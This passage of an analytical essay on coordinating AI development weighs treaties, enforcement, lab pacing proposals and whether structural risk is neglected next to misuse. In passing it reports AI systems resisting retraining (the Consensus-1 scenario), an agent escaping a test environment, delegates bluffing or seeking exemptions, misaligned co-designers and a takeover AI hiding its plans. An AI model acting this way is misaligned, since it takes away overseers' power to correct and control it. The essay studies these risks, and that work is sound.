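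Neither method would find a data centre that the laboratory had hidden. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Foreign governments learned the programme's full scale only from defectors. A largely automated AI project would have fewer people who could defect. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, but developers need fewer chips as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 6,000 three years from now.

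AI could also make it easier for many parties to negotiate. Ten parties form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, which is too many for diplomats but easy for AI delegates working in parallel. Good AI advisers might also prevent disastrous misjudgements. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders who started it had realised it would be a total war. But a delegate that negotiates better may also bluff better. Judging by the ten-company game, a loyal delegate would also try to get its owner exempted from the rules. In the simulated fishery, agents easily drafted laws that would save the group but then voted against them.

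Greater wealth might make everyone more willing to compromise. Suppose a person's well-being is the logarithm of her wealth, measured in multiples of bare subsistence, and dying counts as zero. She can fight an equally rich neighbour for everything he owns, but she dies if she loses. At ten times subsistence, fighting is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is above 77%. At a thousand times subsistence, her chance has to be above 91%. This effect depends on human psychology, though, and a company or an AI system may want its second trillion dollars as much as its first.

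Getting the holders of AI to keep their promises is harder. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty should first deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they broke the rules. The deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. Under a similar AI treaty, if a secret training run were worth $100 billion and inspectors had a one-in-four chance of discovering it, the deposit would have to exceed $400 billion. No deposit would be large enough if cheating could bring decisive power over everyone else.

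A more ambitious proposal is for rivals to jointly build an AI that enforces their treaty. In the AI 2027 scenario, American and Chinese AI systems design one called Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce the treaty's terms, and it gives those terms priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain it, so neither country could break its promise simply by changing its mind.

The two countries would first have to trust what they had built. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked honest to expert reviewers but could be made to cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could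 still misunderstand what their program would do. An AI built from neural networks would be much harder to check than a short program. For the same reason, Assadi doubts that future AI systems will be able to prove their good faith by showing one another their code, which may be no clearer to them than our brains are to us.

In the main version of the scenario with an aligned American AI, the Chinese AI that helps design Consensus-1 is misaligned. A treaty negotiated this way could reliably uphold a bargain that one of the two governments never wanted.

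Even if both designers are loyal, an AI that resists retraining prevents the two countries from correcting a mistake they later recognise, as well as preventing either from backing out. A better design might allow changes when both governments agree, and limit the AI to inspecting chips and reporting breaches, but the governments would then have to punish the cheat themselves. An AI strong enough to do the punishing would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and anyone who captured it would have the concentrated power that people fear from a coup.

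### Living behind a strong defence

A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, possibly including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers, though more numerous, had no ships that could reach them.

If AI made software nearly impossible to hack and borders easy to defend, a country might be able to keep humans in charge of its companies and accept slower growth without fearing invasion. This would protect companies less, since a firm with perfect security can still lose all its customers to a cheaper competitor. The country would therefore have to restrict trade or subsidise its slower firms. Its citizens would also need influence over their own government, which strong borders would not give them.

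Assadi leaves open whether technology will favour defence in the long run. If it does, groups that care about things other than winning could compete hard until they were secure and then live by their own values. They would have to give up a lot of present consumption and become secure before competition changed what they wanted.

### The attempts of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that laboratories must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. He says commercial incentives can make those risks worse by causing a race to the bottom.

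On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

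In September, an agent escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI responded by pausing work on its strongest models. Constantin reports that the company said the pause set it back against its competitors. The pause shows that a company will sometimes restrain itself alone, but the setback is a reason for it to prefer rules that also bind its competitors. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

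OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as saying that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

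Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes collaboration but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on how well models predict text. One is that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but Anthropic's combined capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

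A developer could also, at almost no cost, make its score look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

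Kaplan's reply suggests that OpenAI's measure is inadequate on its own, but the exchange is still some progress. Two rivals published figures that laboratories rarely share, which reduces the private information that makes bargaining difficult. Neither has found a way to ensure that promises are kept. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually, so any one laboratory could presumably abandon them.

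Governments have made vaguer commitments. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. His proposal is so far only a request, but it could lead to strong multilateral coordination if the overseers got access to data centres and the largest countries accepted penalties.

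Antitrust law is another obstacle, at least in the United States. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit doesn't show that such an agreement exists, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Companies that agree to produce less may be trying to protect the public or to raise their prices, and they will say they are protecting the public in either case. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

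Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses principles for such laws. A national law could bind every laboratory in the United States, but binding a Chinese laboratory would require a similar law in China or a treaty between the two governments.

These efforts all attempt multilateral coordination, but none comes close to creating a world government, and none would give defenders a lasting advantage. They weaken the claim that competitors will never try to slow down together, but for now the fifth premise still describes what is happening.

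### Whether steering needs a centre

Some writers on the long-term future use the term "deliberate steering" for shaping the world by looking far enough ahead to anticipate new forces and influence how they develop. Reacting to each new technology only after it has spread does not count. To steer deliberately, people need to understand where a development is leading, care about the result, and coordinate well enough to change it.

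Many groups with different values could steer deliberately if they spotted harmful dynamics early and agreed to prevent them. No single person or office would have to make every decision, and the groups could leave most choices to individuals. A well-informed liberal democracy could work this way. A singleton might not steer deliberately even with complete power, since it could have no interest in the distant future.

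A central authority can act faster and doesn't have to persuade rivals, but it relies on its own forecasts and needs enough internal discipline to carry out its plans. Separate groups are more likely to notice one another's mistakes, but they have to agree on what is happening before they can act, and anyone who benefits from delay can prolong the argument.

Some decisions have to bind everyone, such as a limit on self-improving AI if a single breach would defeat it. A narrow shared institution could enforce that limit and leave other decisions to countries, companies and individuals. Its members would have to set it up while they could still inspect one another's data centres, and they would have to keep a way of changing its rules that no member could use alone.

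## Whether the risk is neglected compared with bad actors

Building a shared institution of that kind would take a great deal of political effort, and governments also have to stop terrorists, hackers and fraudsters from using AI. People who call the loss of collective steering neglected by comparison are claiming that it gets less attention than bad actors do and that it deserves more than it gets. Counting documents gives a rough measure of attention, but how much the problem deserves is harder to judge because it depends on how likely the loss is and how much good extra work would do.

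### Easy bombs and worse warming

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals or at coordinating between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

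Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people, enough to destroy hundreds of cities even if everyone else behaves perfectly. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability.

Now suppose that burning fossil fuels warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. One reckless driver in a million would make no difference. The damage would come from billions of ordinary people who burn fuel because it saves them money. Bostrom calls this Type-2b: a great many actors have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world. (In his Type-2a, a few powerful states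 each have a reason to strike first.)

The remedies differ too. If bombs were easy to make, preventing attacks would require policing that catches anyone who starts to prepare one. That policing alone would not stop the warming, because governments would still have to agree on what to forbid.

The obedient-AI world resembles the warming case in that it has no malicious people in it. Unlike in the warming case, though, people could lose their say over the economy while output rose every year and nobody died. That would not count as devastation by Bostrom's definition, so even a theory that readily accounts for harm without malice could fail to cover this harm.

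### Counting documents

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides the best count of which AI risks people write about. It collects documents that classify the risks of AI and sorts every risk in them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The figures below are from the 2025 version, which covers 65 documents and 1,612 risks.

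| Category | Share of documents that cover it | Share of all risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse (whole domain) | 71% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 6% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 5% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 3% |
| Governance failure | 30% | 4% |
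| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |

It is fairer to compare single categories than whole domains, and competitive dynamics appears in a little over a third as many documents as cyberattacks and weapons do. Comparing the 21% for competitive dynamics with the 71% for misuse would suggest that misuse gets more than three times the attention, but the 71% covers a domain of three categories. The domain that contains competitive dynamics, socioeconomic and environmental harm, appears in 76% of documents, though much of that is about jobs, inequality and electricity.

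The categories also fit the argument badly. Slattery and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. If every company raced with safe and obedient AI, the resulting harm would fall outside this definition. The category "loss of human agency" comes closer, but it covers everything from a person relying on a chatbot to a society that has delegated its key decisions. The repository has no category for humanity losing the ability to choose its direction, so it can't be used to count how many of the 65 documents discuss that risk.

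About 50 multi-agent risks come from only about three documents, which suggests that a few specialists had written a lot about them and almost everyone else had written nothing. The specialist report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described these risks in 2025 as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". It gave two reasons: systems of many advanced agents were still rare, and single agents already posed plenty of unsolved problems. The first reason quickly became outdated, as millions of people now have a personal agent.

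Laws and policy proposals show a similar gap, but the evidence is weaker. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them US federal proposals. Multi-agent risks and power centralisation were among the five least covered categories. But no misuse category was among the five most covered, which included security flaws in AI systems, privacy and governance failure. The researchers warn that the model tended to find coverage wherever a document used the language of governance. The results suggest that lawmakers rarely write about interacting AI systems, but not that they focus on bad actors instead.

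Funding and staffing would be better measures of neglect than how often each risk is mentioned. Nobody seems to have published figures that compare either one for misuse and the loss of collective steering.

### What companies and governments test for

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets four thresholds at which it thinks AI calls for stronger protection. Two are about chemical and biological weapons. Another is about misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The last is about AI that can automate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

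Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets no threshold for competition, yet competition changed the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic, itself one of the competing developers, describes the same situation as the ten-company game. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

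OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the second framework to meet legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

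AI developers' frameworks do cover loss of control, but usually in a narrower sense than this argument needs. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 framework covers whether people can still understand and oversee its AI systems and whether models can tell when they are being tested or monitored, while Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers misaligned models that might undermine human control. Both deal with a developer losing control of its own model, so the world of obedient AIs would pass their tests.

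Public bodies go a little further. The Code of Practice counts loss of control as a systemic risk. Stix and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the loss to be irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The report's 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by the security company SOCRadar. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

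A slow loss of control would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The loss of collective steering might be plausible, severe and new. It wouldn't be instantaneous, but it could be irremediable. It fails on measurability because nobody has a good way to measure how well humanity can steer. Requiring measurability is sensible, since a company can't run a safety programme on things it can't test, but a risk can be hard to measure and still be large.

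Companies also have a decent excuse for neglecting this risk, because they test one model at a time, and no test of a single model will show what happens when ten thousand firms use it against each other. Legislators don't have that excuse, but GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers also adopt the companies' categories, they will regulate only what a laboratory can test.

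### Two essays that weigh the dangers

Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts wondered whether people were paying too little attention to the wide spread of dangerous AI. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this most likely if safety was much harder than capability, if progress depended more on software than on chips, and if laboratories could not keep their software secret. In a variant, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't defend the world against the unsafe systems that follow.

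Her intuition was that people paid more attention to failures of incentives among a few actors, such as arms races, than among many. Both are structural risks, so her comparison doesn't support the claim that this risk is neglected compared with bad actors. If she was right, the people around her in 2020 were already worrying about competition but overlooked the number of competitors. She also said she wasn't sure that her scenarios were distinct or underemphasised. They involve unsafe AI, too, so they are of little use for judging a world where everybody's AI is obedient.

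Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on open weights in Astral Codex Ten compares the dangers more directly. He thinks the public would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He thinks hacking doesn't qualify, because governments would act after criminals had done some billions of dollars of damage. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to provoke a crackdown before a huge one becomes possible. He admits that attacks are so rare that a small one might not happen in time. He thinks an AI takeover does qualify, because a clever AI would hide its plans until it could win.

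The essay leaves out collective steering. Alexander comes close when he says open weights could decide whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but that is about each person's independence from big companies. A country of free yeomen with excellent AI might still be unable to agree on anything. One essay about one policy is weak evidence that the whole field neglects the risk, and Critch, Christiano and others have argued about multipolar failure for years. Still, the omission is easy to make, because crime, terrorism and takeover all have somebody or something to blame.

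His test is hard to apply here. A slow loss of influence would give people years of warning, which seems to be a reason to wait. But the early signs might look like good news, as they do in the production web story, and there might never be a moment of general panic. If the fourth premise is right, people who waited until they were unhappy could already have lost their leverage.

### The case for putting bad actors first

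Misuse is already happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, though nobody has said how many.

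The longer record shows the same pattern. Malicious use is the largest group in the AI Incident Database, with 283 incidents, followed by failures of AI systems, with 261. In a later count of 426 misuse incidents, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 329, or 77%, under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Most recorded misuse is therefore far less severe than mass murder. These databases are also biased, because an incident needs a date and usually a victim to be recorded. They include a deepfake of someone's boss asking for a bank transfer, but not a ministry that gradually stops understanding its own tax system.

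Misuse is also easier to measure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes how the company evaluated its Astra model over a few days and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a network, but they can't run an experiment to see whether people would still be steering a civilisation a decade after a model was introduced into it.

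The remedies for attacks by bad actors are also clearer. The British agency found nothing new in the autumn's attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Officials can act on that finding right away, but they wouldn't know what to do after reading about evolutionary futures.

Another argument for this order of priorities is that it may also solve the other problem. If the world gets through the next few years without a catastrophe, it will have better AI to help it think about slow ones. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, on its page *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists this among the reasons someone might not find the topic pressing. But like a loyal AI's warnings, this help is little use to someone who would lose too much by stopping alone.

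### Whether structural risk deserves more

Experts who have compared this risk with the risk from bad actors rate them similarly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025, so that participants could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They rated the harm they expected by 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

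| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical mitigations | 12% | 7% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The two business-as-usual estimates are close enough that their margins of error overlap, so the experts thought the two risks were about equally severe. Yet the literature in MIT's repository covers bad actors nearly three times as often as structural risk. This is the best evidence that structural risk gets less attention than it deserves.

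The survey's ratings may be skewed because experts rated only risks in their own area, and people who study competitive dynamics may be the ones who fear them most. When all respondents chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The survey also covers only the period to 2030, which is too soon for most of the long-run loss of control.

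The experts' estimate fell from 16.6% to 7% when they imagined that governments and companies "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. The drop is surprising because it makes competition look at least as fixable as misuse, but in a race it is uncertain whether governments and companies will make those efforts. Saeri and colleagues also can't tell whether the experts saw mitigation as easy or whether high estimates had further to fall.

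Attention has grown since 2024, when 12% of documents in the first version of the repository covered competitive dynamics, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The rise to 21% means that roughly eight or nine of the 22 documents added in between covered it, a much higher rate than before. The average document covered about a third of the categories in both versions, so the rise isn't explained by documents covering more categories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the December 2025 update, which added a paper that separates gradual from sudden loss of control. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes monitoring the whole AI ecosystem and building institutions for AI agents in its research priorities, and a companion report makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles.

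The field may still be small, even after growing from almost nothing. But 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on, is cautious about this one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, it says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and that the best interventions are unclear. It grants that there may be no good solutions, and that some futures run by benevolent AI might be nearly as good as others. It still calls the problem potentially very important and wants more people to work on clarifying it. This recommendation for more research falls well short of advising people to leave work on bioweapons to do it.

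Uncertainty about solutions matters because the next researcher should go where she can do the most good, which may not be the largest problem. Suppose the two risks are equally bad, and each doubling of a field's staff achieves as much as the last, but a doubling achieves five times as much for misuse as for structural risk. One more person then does twice as much good on structural risk if ten times as many people work on misuse, but more good on misuse if only three times as many do. These numbers are invented, and without real ones the claim about what structural risk deserves can't be settled in general.

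A modest version of the claim that this risk is neglected holds up fairly well. Some work on structural risk is cheap and hardly anyone seems to have done it, such as measuring whether people can still overrule or replace the AI their institutions use. It would be hard to argue that enough of this work already exists. But moving large sums away from cybersecurity during a wave of attacks would need a much better case than anyone has made.

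### Policies for one danger or both

Some policies reduce both the risk from bad actors and the risk of losing human control in the long run, so addressing one doesn't always mean neglecting the other. Other policies help with only one, and a few may make the other worse.

| Policy | Bad actors | Loss of collective steering |
|---|---|---|
| Letting only closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA | Helps | No effect |
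| Filters that stop models giving weapons advice | Helps | No effect |
| Taxing AI revenue progressively | No effect | Helps |
| Tracking human influence over institutions | No effect | Helps |
| Restricting open weights | Helps | Could help or harm |
| Watching everyone all the time | Helps | Probably harms |
| Enforced limits on every frontier developer | Helps | Helps |

Bostrom made the DNA proposal and also described the most extreme form of surveillance, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He uses it to illustrate what stopping easy bombs could require, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known. The drawback for collective steering is that whoever runs the tags would be very hard to vote out.

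Whether to restrict open weights is harder to judge. Restrictions would keep dangerous models from some criminals, and a treaty would have to cover fewer competitors. They would also make everyone more dependent on a handful of suppliers. Which effect matters more depends on whether those suppliers can agree on anything. If they can't, the restrictions would concentrate power without slowing the race.

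Limits on all frontier developers seem best in theory. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough, with countries harmonising their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Fear of bioweapons may well persuade governments to set up a body to do this, since that danger is easier to explain to voters than a gradual loss of human influence. Once the body's inspectors had access to data centres, they could also check compliance with a limit on how fast AI improves itself. But governments would still have to agree on that limit, and a body designed only to keep weapons advice from terrorists would have no reason to ask for one.
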